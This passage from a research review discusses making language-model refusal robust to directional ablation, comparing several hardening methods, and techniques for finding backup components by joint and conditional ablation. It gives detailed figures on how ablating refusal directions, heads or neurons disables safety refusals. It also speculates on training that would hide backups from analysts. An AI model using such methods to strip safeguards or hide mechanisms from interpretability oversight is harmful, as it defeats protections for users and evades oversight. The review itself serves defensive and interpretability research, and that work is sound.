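1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal. The search starts from the difference in means and adjusts it by gradient descent, so that adding the direction causes refusals and ablating it prevents them.
2. Ablate the new direction together with all the directions from earlier rounds, at every layer and position, whenever the model processes a harmful prompt.
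3. With that ablation in place, train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts. On 4,700 harmless prompts, train it without any ablation to keep its output probabilities close to those of the original model.
4. Return to the first step, for ten rounds in all.

The second step needs some care because the directions may overlap. If they do, subtracting them one after another can fail, since removing the second may put back some of the first. Coalson and Hong instead compute a set of perpendicular directions that span the same space, collect them as the columns of a matrix Q, and remove the whole space at once:

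h′ = h − QQᵀh

The third step creates the redundancy. The model is trained on harmful prompts with the old directions removed, so strengthening the signal along those directions cannot reduce its errors. Only changes that produce refusal in another way can. Dropout has a similar effect but removes activations at random, whereas this method removes the parts already known to matter. The harmless prompts include 200 that only sound dangerous, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

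This kind of redundancy is fairly easy to add. In the two models where Coalson and Hong made the comparison, training small add-on matrices with about 5% as many parameters as the model worked about as well as changing all the weights. Ordinary behaviour changed little. Llama3-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks went from 61.2% to 61.0%, and the model answered 92% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, down from 98%. Someone looking only at the outputs would have little reason to suspect that the refusal mechanism had been rebuilt.

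### Removing all ten directions

To find out whether keeping the earlier directions ablated matters, Coalson and Hong trained a second version of Llama3-8B in which each round ablated only the newest direction. They then tested both versions by adding each direction separately to the activations on 200 harmless prompts and by removing the directions cumulatively on 200 harmful ones.

| Llama3-8B | Training ablated all directions found so far | Training ablated only the newest direction |
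|---|---|---|
| Directions that, when added, cut compliance with harmless prompts below 80% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Directions that, when added, cut it below 10% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmful compliance with nothing ablated | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance with all ten ablated | 1% | 97% |

In both versions, adding any one of several directions can trigger refusal, so the two look broadly alike on this test. Ablating the directions together distinguishes them almost completely. A direction can therefore be sufficient to trigger a behaviour without being a backup.

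Suppose a model refuses whenever its total refusal signal reaches 1, and two directions each supply 0.6 on a harmful prompt. Adding a signal of 1 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, so both directions pass the addition test. But removing either one on the harmful prompt leaves 0.6, and the model complies, so it needs both to refuse. If each had supplied 1 on the harmful prompt, the model would still have refused with either one removed. Adding a direction shows whether the later layers respond to it, but redundancy also depends on how much signal the remaining directions carry when one is missing.

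The difference in training explains the result. The second version trained with only the newest direction ablated, so it could reduce its errors by relying on directions from earlier rounds and didn't have to learn to refuse without them. Coalson and Hong suspect that this concentrates refusal in fewer features. The second version did have some redundancy, since harmful compliance rose steadily as they removed more directions and didn't jump at the first removal, but that redundancy ran out before the tenth direction.

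Coalson and Hong conclude from the 1% figure that the ten directions mediate refusal redundantly. The figure shows only that refusal doesn't need any of them. Once all ten are removed, none can be compensating for another, so something outside the list must be producing the refusals. The evidence that the listed directions matter comes from the addition test and from their activity in the intact model. An analyst who removed all ten together would still see almost no effect, and could wrongly conclude that they play no part in refusal.

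This test is also fairly lenient, because by the tenth round the model is being trained with all ten directions removed. A harder test is to find a new direction in the finished model and ablate that. When Coalson and Hong did this in Llama3-8B, ablating a newly estimated difference in means left harmful compliance at 0%, but ablating a direction found by gradient search raised it to 17%, more than ablating all ten old directions together had. In the three other models they tested this way, neither kind of direction raised it above 1.5%. The redundancy in Llama3-8B is therefore substantial but incomplete, and the directions removed during training are a poor guide to where its refusal mechanism ended up.

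### Directions that are hardly active

The first five directions are active even when nothing has been ablated. Coalson and Hong measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations of Llama3-8B, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For directions 1 to 5, it averaged 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful prompts and 0.03 or less on harmless ones. These five therefore resemble duplicates that work together more than dormant backups. Some prompts written to trick the model into complying reduced the activity of the first two directions by more than half, but that of the next three by only 25% to 45%.

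Directions 6 to 10 had a similarity of about zero on all the prompts. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have pushed refusal into another form, such as a nonlinear operation, that a search for single directions doesn't capture. This would also explain why the model still refuses with all ten directions removed, but they have not identified such a mechanism.

The search procedure itself may be part of the explanation. It chooses a direction partly by how much ablating it reduces refusal in the current model. If training with the directions it finds has given the model several working routes to refusal, no single ablation reduces refusal much, and the search has little basis for choosing among candidates. It still returns the best one it finds in each round, however weak.

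The requirement that each direction be new is also lenient. A candidate of length 1 passes if the part of it outside the space of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001. A later direction could therefore be almost a combination of earlier ones, and Coalson and Hong measured the activity of only the new part. Even so, eight of the ten directions were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones in the finished model, and these eight must include at least three of the last five.

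Coalson and Hong also ablated individual neurons that matter for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. In three of four standard models, this raised harmful compliance to at least 85% while reducing benchmark accuracy by less than 8%. In the retrained models, harmful compliance didn't pass 85% until accuracy had fallen by about 19%. They interpret this as greater redundancy among neurons. But refusal might instead have come to share neurons with other functions, so that removing it also damages them. Either change would increase the loss of accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which one occurred.

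### Moving a mechanism instead of duplicating it

DeepRefusal, an earlier method that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also trains a model under ablation, but it uses a single direction, estimated once before training. At each training step, the method selects each layer with probability p, then ablates the direction at each token position in the selected layers with the same probability. At the preferred setting, p = 0.5, a given position in a given layer loses the direction about a quarter of the time. This is meant to make the model rebuild its refusal after losing the direction at unpredictable points.

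Xie and colleagues then ablated the direction everywhere and measured how often the model complied with harmful prompts. They tested both the original direction and one re-estimated on the trained model. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B at different values of p. The last column is the share of harmless requests the model wrongly refused.

| p | Harmful compliance, original direction ablated | Harmful compliance, re-estimated direction ablated | Harmless requests refused |
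|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

In the row for p = 0.3, training had mostly moved the refusal mechanism to a new place, where it again depended on a single direction. Removing the original direction raised harmful compliance to just 11.1%, which on its own would suggest that refusal had become robust, but removing the re-estimated direction still disabled most refusals. Relocation and redundancy both make the original component look unnecessary, and only a new search in the trained model can distinguish them.

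The refusal direction can move even without ablation during training. When Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B ordinary refusal training, ablating the original direction produced 20.7% harmful compliance, and ablating a re-estimated one produced 73.3%. Ablating a direction taken from an earlier version of a model therefore gives weak evidence about the current version. After DeepRefusal training, Llama2-7B still depended partly on a single direction, since harmful compliance was 0.0% with the original direction ablated but 36.9% with the re-estimated one ablated.

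These percentages should not be taken as precise. Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal as a comparison, and when they ablated a re-estimated difference in means, they found 16.0% harmful compliance in Llama3-8B and 1.0% in Llama2-7B. Xie and colleagues had found 0.2% and 36.9% in their main experiment, so the two groups disagree about which model is more robust. They used different test prompts and may have used differently trained weights, so the disagreement is hard to trace to one cause.

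Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, which worked badly. After this training, ablating the original direction gave 69.3% harmful compliance, and ablating a re-estimated one gave 75.8%. They report that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Coalson and Hong's method also looks for new directions during training, but it does so once per round and keeps every earlier direction ablated. That may be why it succeeds where simple updating fails, although the two methods also differ in other ways, including their training data and how they search.

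### Changing how refusals are worded

A model can also be made resistant to ablation without training under ablation. Averaged over four models and two kinds of direction, Coalson and Hong's method allowed 2.5% harmful compliance after a single ablation. The next-best method allowed about 5.5%, and it perturbs the model's input embeddings during training but never ablates a direction. Another approach changes only the training text.

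In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that standard refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction because they are short and formulaic. They therefore fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts, each paired with a longer response combining a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a brief ethical reason. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused before and after they removed its most influential refusal direction.

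| Model | Original model, before → after | Extended refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

The effect is large and holds in all three models. Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute it to a refusal signal spread over more dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts. The ablation reduced this distance by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 13% in the retrained version.

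The removal also did more damage to the retrained models' other abilities. The retrained Llama-2-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, whereas the original model lost less than a point. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal has become more intertwined with the model's other functions. This differs from having a backup, because removing a mechanism that has a backup should do little harm to the rest of the model. An intertwined mechanism may be hard to isolate even if only one copy exists.

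Their experiment also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the ablation failed because it removed the wrong direction. They estimated their candidate directions from activations on the prompt, before the response begins. At that point a standard model is about to refuse, but a model trained on extended refusals is about to write a neutral overview and refuses only later, so its activations there may contain less of the refusal mechanism. Repeating the estimate at the point in the response where the refusal starts would help settle this.

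Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an account of why uniform wording would concentrate the signal. Consider the first token of a refusal, t, and let w(t) be the vector that the model's output matrix assigns to it. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer activation is:

gradient = −w(t) + average of the output vectors of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities

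If every refusal in the training set begins with "I", the first term is the same for every example, so training pushes the activations on very different harmful prompts in much the same direction. More varied openings would make these directions vary more.

To measure concentration, Labunets takes the activation on each harmful prompt, subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of the matrix give its strength along a set of perpendicular directions. Its stable rank is:

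stable rank = sum of the squared singular values / largest squared singular value

If the squared singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 10/8 = 1.25, close to the value of 1 that a single direction would give. Four equal values give a stable rank of 4. For the opening tokens themselves, the same measure is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals start alike and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. The stable rank of the activations was much lower, around 1 to 3 in the layers and datasets that Labunets compared.

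Labunets tested the account on the language model OLMo-2 1B. In the more controlled of two experiments, he trained versions of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different refusal openings from 1 to 16. He compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. Those trained on more varied openings tended to have a higher stable rank in the middle and later layers, and to lose fewer refusals when one direction was ablated. In the other experiment, he left the model unchanged and selected sets of harmful prompts whose refusals opened in more or fewer ways. The pattern was similar, although the loss of refusals was only slightly smaller for sets with more varied openings.

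This fits the results on extended refusals, whose openings differ from topic to topic. But extended refusals also change the length and content of the response, and Labunets varied only the opening, so his experiments don't establish that the varied openings caused those results. He thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

A higher stable rank doesn't establish redundancy either. A signal split equally among three directions has a higher stable rank than a signal in one direction, but it is still a plain sum, as in the earlier toy examples, so removing one direction loses a third of the signal and nothing compensates. Labunets and Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, so they can't tell whether refusal in their models has backups or is only spread out. Of the methods discussed here, only Coalson and Hong's has withstood the joint ablation of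 many directions.

### From directions to heads

Most circuit research ablates heads and MLP layers, and redundancy among directions does not necessarily imply redundancy among those components. A head writes to the residual stream along many directions. One head could feed all ten of Coalson and Hong's directions, and ablating it would then disable refusal despite the redundancy downstream. Twenty heads could also all write along a single direction, in which case ablating any one of them might have little effect, even though ablating the direction would remove the behaviour. Coalson and Hong's experiment with neurons partly addresses this gap, but they ablated the neurons in large groups and did not trace a circuit.

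*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) applies the training idea to attention heads. It starts from the finding that refusal often depends on a small set of heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. In Llama-3, ablating 50 heads was enough to make the model answer harmful requests that it normally refuses. The proposed training applies dropout to whole heads, which encourages the model to spread refusal over more of them. Unlike Coalson and Hong's procedure, it doesn't identify the heads that currently matter and keep them switched off until others can take over.

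The range of models is also narrow. The models described here have at most 14 billion parameters, and Coalson and Hong tested none trained to reason at length before answering. They note that such models may represent refusal differently, possibly in a nonlinear form, and that their method may not apply directly.

These researchers all wanted refusal to withstand interference, and none trained a model to mislead an analyst. Their training rewards a model for continuing to refuse, whether or not its backups are visible in the intact run. In Llama3-8B, five of the directions were visibly active on harmful prompts, so an analyst who looked for more than one could have found several. Training that also penalised this activity might produce backups much harder to detect, but these experiments don't show whether it would work or how much it would harm ordinary performance.

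## Removing suspected backups together

A backup can hide the effect of removing a component only while the backup is working. The most direct test is therefore a joint ablation, which removes the component and its suspected backup in the same run. If this does much more damage than the two separate ablations combined, one probably compensates for the loss of the other. Choosing what to remove together is difficult because a model contains far too many combinations to test them all.

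### How the name-completion backups came to light

The best-known backups belong to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this circuit to 26 attention heads. On such prompts, the model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averages 3.56.

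Several heads in the earlier layers detect that "John" has occurred twice. Four later heads use this information to steer the three primary heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) away from "John". The primary heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues developed a form of patching that changes what one head sends to the output but keeps the other heads from responding. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names, none repeated. This method identified the three primary heads and the two suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

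Most roles in the circuit had several heads, so Wang and colleagues suspected they might have missed some. They ablated all three primary heads at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the patching in the ablated model and selected the eight heads with the most direct influence on the answer. Because the joint ablation had so little effect, they found these backup heads only by going on to examine the ablated model.

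The eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four act much like the primary heads, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues also chose where to cut off the list, so other heads may contribute too.

### Joint and summed losses

Gong and colleagues measured these heads again in 2026, using zero ablation and a slightly different set of prompts, on which the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. The table shows how much of that difference each ablation removed. The last column is calculated from the other two.

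| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

The interaction is defined as before, except that the losses L now count as positive:

Interaction = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

A and B can be single components or groups. If A is the three primary heads and B is the eight backups, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is more than half of the joint loss. Removing either group alone would not reveal this interaction.

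The formula also shows how the effect of removing B depends on the primary heads. While the primary heads are working, removing the backups causes a loss of 0.30. Once the primary heads are gone, it causes a loss of 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, more than three times as much. When Gong and colleagues removed the same number of random heads, the joint loss was close to the sum of the separate losses.

Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remained, and the model still preferred the correct name on 71% of the prompts. Other heads seem to explain much of this. When Gong and colleagues ablated the primary heads, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39. Part of that second gain probably comes from the suppressing heads, which McDougall and colleagues found suppress less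 when the primary heads are gone. A joint ablation of every known backup can therefore still understate how much the primary heads contribute.

### Reading an interaction

A negative interaction usually means that two components act in sequence. Suppose a passes a signal to b, and b passes it to the output. Removing either one or both lowers performance by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in all 36 pairings of the four steering heads with the nine earlier heads that supply them with information.

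They also tested how the primary heads affect the importance of each backup, replacing activations with ones from three-name prompts. Removing head 10.2 reduced performance by 0.05 with the primary heads in place and by 0.31 without them, as expected of a backup. Heads 10.6 and 11.9 changed in the same direction, but by less. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer to helping it when the primary heads were removed. But heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 mattered about equally in both conditions, although they are three of the four that most resemble the primary heads. On this measure, they work alongside the primary heads rather than backing them up. An interaction between two groups therefore doesn't show that every member of one group backs up the other.

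The choice of metric can also produce a positive interaction. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 logits, and two heads each add 1.5 logits to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 0.5, and removing both leaves the answer 1 logit behind. The losses add up, so the interaction measured in logits is zero. But the model still answers correctly when either head is removed alone and fails only when both are removed, so if the metric is accuracy, two heads with no redundancy look like perfect backups.

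The same problem affects KL divergence, a common measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. For small changes to the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Two equal changes in the same direction therefore produce four times the divergence of one, which is twice the sum of their separate divergences. Logit differences are safer for measuring interactions, but some of the most striking joint ablation results use the other two metrics.

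### Every subset of six neurons

If a group is small enough, researchers can test every combination of its members. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly become important on the same prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer. After the word "an", it promotes words that begin with a vowel.

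When Shilov and colleagues removed all six neurons from the otherwise intact model, the output changed drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 over 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. So nothing else in the model makes up for the loss of the whole group.

They then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. For this experiment they had already silenced almost every other MLP neuron in the same six layers, so the results concern redundancy within the group.

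| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Single ablations would suggest that none of the six neurons matters. Yet keeping only the neuron in layer 14 holds the divergence to 0.68, so that neuron has a strong effect. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can replace it, and keeping only those two holds the divergence to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

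The neurons contribute unequally, so this isn't a simple k-of-n scheme, in which any k of the n parts would be enough. The layer-14 neuron alone does better than the neurons in layers 2, 8 and 13 together, which leave a divergence of 2.20. The damage therefore depends on which neurons are removed, not just how many.

KL divergence also does not show where the redundancy lies. Each neuron may simply add to the logits of words that begin with a vowel, and removing one may have little effect on the KL divergence because those words already have nearly all the probability. Measuring the logits for the same 64 subsets would show whether the contributions add up or the later layers level them off.

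By contrast, in a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore need to test each group for redundancy separately.

### Redundancy in small sorting models

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten four-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers and tested them on lists longer than those in training. Ye ranked each model's 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 MLP layers) by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated, and separately by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's weights. A "Gradient Bloat" is a component that ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation.

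Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing a model's whole set together lowered it by 43.8. The joint loss is about 14 times the average separate loss. Ye describes it as 14 times greater than the separate results predict, but the natural prediction is the sum of the separate losses. Ye's counts average about 3.5 such heads per model. If those are the components Ye removed, their separate losses add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is roughly four times as large.

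The ten models also varied widely. In one, separate removals slightly improved accuracy on average, while joint removal cut it from 73% to zero. In another, separate removals lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and joint removal lowered it by 14, less than twice the average separate loss. Ye's metric counts a list as correct only if every number is in the right place, so some of the excess loss could arise as in the accuracy example above. Ye hasn't tested whether pretrained language models show the pattern.

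Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these components, since none of them is important individually. But the joint ablations show that the components matter a great deal as a group, so their high gradient rankings may have been accurate, and the single ablations may have been misleading.

### The cost of searching

Wang and colleagues had a good idea of which heads to remove together because they already understood the circuit. Without such a lead, the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form:

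- Pairs: 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296
- Triples: 144 × 143 × 142 / 6 = 487,344
- Sets of eleven, the size of the primary and backup groups combined: about 9 quadrillion

Gong and colleagues took 2.9 seconds on one GPU to ablate every head of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on 48 prompts. At that rate, ablating all pairs would take about three and a half minutes and all triples a little under three hours, but all sets of eleven would take around six million years. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads and runs more slowly, the pairs alone would take about a day and the triples about a year.

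Removing components only in pairs may show no effect. If three components are each sufficient for a behaviour, removing any two leaves the third to produce it. More generally, if any k of n components are enough, the behaviour fails only once n − k + 1 of them are removed, and removing fewer has no effect.

### Putting components back

There is a much cheaper way to find one group whose joint removal stops the behaviour. It begins with everything removed:

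1. Ablate all 144 heads and check that the behaviour is absent.
2. Put one head back and test again.
3. If the behaviour is still absent, leave that head in place. If it returns, ablate the head again.
4. Do the same with each remaining head in turn.

Removing the heads that are still ablated after 144 tests stops the behaviour. No smaller part of this set would be enough, provided that removing more components never restores the behaviour. To see why, take any head h in the set. When h was tested, putting it back restored the behaviour, even though all the other heads in the set, and possibly more, were missing. If extra removals never help, putting h back at the end must restore the behaviour too.

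If a behaviour needs any two of three components a, b and c, the result depends on the order in which the researcher puts them back. With all three removed, putting a back does not restore the behaviour, so the researcher leaves a in place. Putting b back as well restores it, so the researcher removes b again, and the same happens with c. The result is the set of components still removed, {b, c}. A different order can give {a, b} or {a, c}, which are equally correct. A component missing from the result may therefore be as important as those in it, and finding the other sets requires repeating the procedure in other orders.

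The order matters even more if the circuit contains a component that everything depends on. Suppose d feeds two interchangeable heads, e and f. If the researcher restores e and f first, the behaviour stays absent because d is still missing, and the procedure ends with only {d} removed. If the researcher restores d first, it ends with {e, f} removed. A researcher looking for backups should therefore start by restoring any component whose single removal stops the behaviour, and leave the suspected backups until last.

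The procedure also needs a threshold for deciding when the behaviour has stopped. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the eleven heads halved the logit difference. Whether that counts as stopping the behaviour depends on the threshold, and a stricter one will generally lead to a larger set.

### When removing more does less damage

In GPT-2 small, removing more heads can do less damage, so the assumption that further removals never help is not strictly true. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads with their values on matching three-name prompts. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The larger removal did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention that Shi and colleagues saw something similar in 2024 when removing connections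 between components.

The other 118 heads are responsible. With the circuit intact, removing them costs 1.44, so they help on balance. With the circuit gone, removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is:

3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 ≈ −2.5

A negative interaction this large shows that the value of the outside heads depends heavily on the circuit. It does not mean that the heads and the circuit are successive steps in one computation. If they were, removing the circuit would make the outside heads useless, but here it made them harmful.

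This violates the assumption about the score, but not necessarily about the behaviour itself. On similar prompts, the intact model's logit difference was 3.56. Removing every head takes it to roughly zero, and removing only the circuit takes it well below zero, so under either ablation the model on average no longer prefers the right name. A researcher who counts the behaviour as present only when the logit difference is clearly positive may therefore still get a valid result, though individual prompts close to the threshold could give the wrong answer.

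In a small example of how this can go wrong, heads a and b each add 1 to the score, head s subtracts 1.5, and the behaviour is present if the score is above zero. The intact model scores 0.5, so removing either a or b alone stops the behaviour. The procedure removes all three heads and then tries putting them back in the order a, b, s. Restoring a raises the score to 1, which brings the behaviour back, so a is removed again. The same happens with b. Restoring s lowers the score to −1.5, so the behaviour remains absent and s stays in the model. The procedure ends with only a and b removed, which makes them look like backups for each other, although the behaviour requires both.

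The suppressing heads in GPT-2 small work much like this, so the risk is real. A second round catches the error in the example, because restoring head a while head b is still ablated gives a score of −0.5, which shows that removing b was enough. This round needs only one test per head still ablated. It doesn't rule out that a much smaller subset would also be enough, because without the assumption, only testing every subset could do that.

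### Damage unrelated to the circuit

As a researcher removes more components, the input to later layers becomes less like what they received in training, so a large joint effect may mean only that the model has broken down. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still completed names well when they removed any one MLP layer except the first, but failed when they removed all eleven later ones. Those layers may back one another up, but this result alone is poor evidence of it, because removing eleven of the model's twelve MLP layers could ruin almost any task.

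A suitable replacement value can limit the damage from removing several heads together. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over three-name prompts built from the same sentence template. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps what the head normally contributes about grammar and position. They found that zero ablation gave noisier results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output.

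Whatever the replacement value, joint ablations need to be compared with ablations of random sets of the same size, which show how much damage to expect from removing that many components. When testing for redundancy, the comparison should cover the interaction between components as well as the total loss. Gong and colleagues made this comparison and found that random sets were roughly additive. Ye's joint ablations remove a sizeable part of a 20-component model, but Ye reports no random sets for comparison.

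Random sets can be too weak a comparison because the eight known backups are all in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, while a random set is spread over all twelve and contains many heads that do little on the task. Gong and colleagues therefore chose, from 5,000 random triples, the 16 that best matched the three primary heads in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change to the output. Removing these triples did not make the known backups stand out as newly important, whereas removing the primary heads did. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of particular heads rather than to any equally severe disturbance.

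A second control is to measure how the same ablation affects an unrelated task. Gong and colleagues removed the three primary heads along with various sets of eight other heads, and recorded accuracy on name completion and KL divergence on unrelated text.

| Eight heads removed with the primary heads | Name-completion accuracy | KL divergence on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| The known backups | 71% | 0.09 |
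| The eight ranked highest by a gradient-based method | 18% | 0.47 |

Removing the second set damages the task much more than removing the first, but the second set contains none of the known backups, and removing it disturbs unrelated text about five times as much. Some of its heads may still matter for completing names, but removing them clearly harms the model in other ways too, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to lost backups. Removing even random heads disturbed unrelated text more than removing the known backups did, with an average divergence of 0.24 for the random heads.

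Ordinary text with little repetition is a better unrelated task for detecting general damage than one that involves copying. A head that copies names may also copy other words, so removing it could harm performance on any copying task even if the model hasn't broken down. A related copying task is useful for testing how specific the backup is.

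## Searching for backups that nobody has listed

Joint ablation worked on the name-completion circuit because Wang and colleagues had already listed eight backup heads. Most behaviours have no such list. Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, a way to search for backups without one. The researcher removes the primary components that are already known, then looks for other components whose removal now has a larger effect than before.

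### Scoring components by how much their effect grows

Let S be the set of primary components and u any other component. The method compares two effects of removing u:

Effect in the intact model = original logits − logits with u removed

Effect without S = logits with S removed − logits with S and u removed

Score of u = E(effect without S) − E(effect in the intact model)

E turns a change in the logits into a single number. If v(i) is the change in the logit of token i, and p(i) is the probability that the intact model gives that token, then:

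E(v) = Σ p(i) × (v(i) − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p(i) × v(i)

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's own predictions and averaged over prompts. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an ablation lowers only the first logit, by 1. Then v̄ = 0.8 and E = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the ablation lowers both logits by 1, E is 0, because the probabilities don't change. E doesn't use the correct answer, so the method also works on unlabelled prompts.

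E squares the changes, as KL divergence roughly does, but a plain sum doesn't show up as redundancy in the score, because the method measures the second effect from the logits of the already damaged model. If u only adds its share to a logit, that share is the same with or without S, and the score is 0. A backup that switches on when S is gone gets a positive score. A suppressing head should get a negative one, since it has less to suppress once the primary heads are gone. Under the compensatory effect described earlier, both responses count as repair.

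The search takes two runs per candidate plus one with only S removed, not counting the intact run. GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads, so it needs 283 runs over the prompts. On one GPU with 48 prompts, the search took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

### What measurements on the intact model can miss

Gong and colleagues justify the removal of S with the proof mentioned earlier, that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an idle component. Their construction has a switch q, which is 1 while the primary components are present and 0 once they are gone. A backup b and an idle component n both have an activation of 1, and the output is:

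logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is the change in the logits that the primary components normally produce, and n does not appear. While q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing b has no effect and the derivative with respect to b, (1 − q) × w, is 0. The removal effect and derivative are also 0 for n. Any score based only on a component's activation, derivative and single-ablation effect must then rate b and n equally. Once q = 0, the bracket equals b, so removing b eliminates all of w, while removing n still has no effect.

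The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, so backups may still leave traces in the intact model. An analyst who examined the weights could see that a later step reads b and that nothing reads n. Comparing the activity of different components may also help.

A second proof concerns primary sets with several members. If S consists of s and t, then:

Effect of u without S − effect of u in the intact model = interaction(u, s) + interaction(u, t) + interaction(u, s, t)

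The last term is the part of the joint effect of all three that their single effects and pairwise interactions don't explain. If y = max(s, t, u) and all three are 1, removing any two leaves y unchanged, so both pairwise interactions are 0 and the three-way interaction is 1. A search through pairs would miss u. Removing s and t together reveals u without a separate test of each combination. The terms can cancel one another, so a score of zero doesn't prove that there are no interactions.

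### Recovering the eight known backups

Gong and colleagues used the three primary heads of the name-completion circuit as input and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranks above a randomly chosen head from the remaining 133. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. There are 1,064 such pairs of heads, so a score of 0.941 means that about 1,001 of them are in the right order.

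| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single-ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after the primary heads are gone | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the primary heads' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Measuring effects only in the damaged model doesn't separate backups from heads that mattered all along, because both can rank highly there. Subtracting each head's effect in the undamaged model provides most of the improvement. The correlation score does almost as well without removing anything. It compares the size of each head's output with that of the primary heads across prompts, and the proof about single components doesn't cover such comparisons.

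The top of the list is less accurate than an ROC-AUC of 0.941 might suggest. Only four of the eight known backups are among the first eight heads, and six are among the first twenty. One reason may be that E squares the effects. A head whose effect grows from 1.0 to 1.2 gains 0.44, while a dormant head whose effect grows from 0 to 0.5 gains only 0.25. When Gong and colleagues divided the two values of E instead of subtracting them, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.984 and all eight backups were among the first twenty heads. They keep the difference as their main score, partly because dividing by an effect close to zero is unstable.

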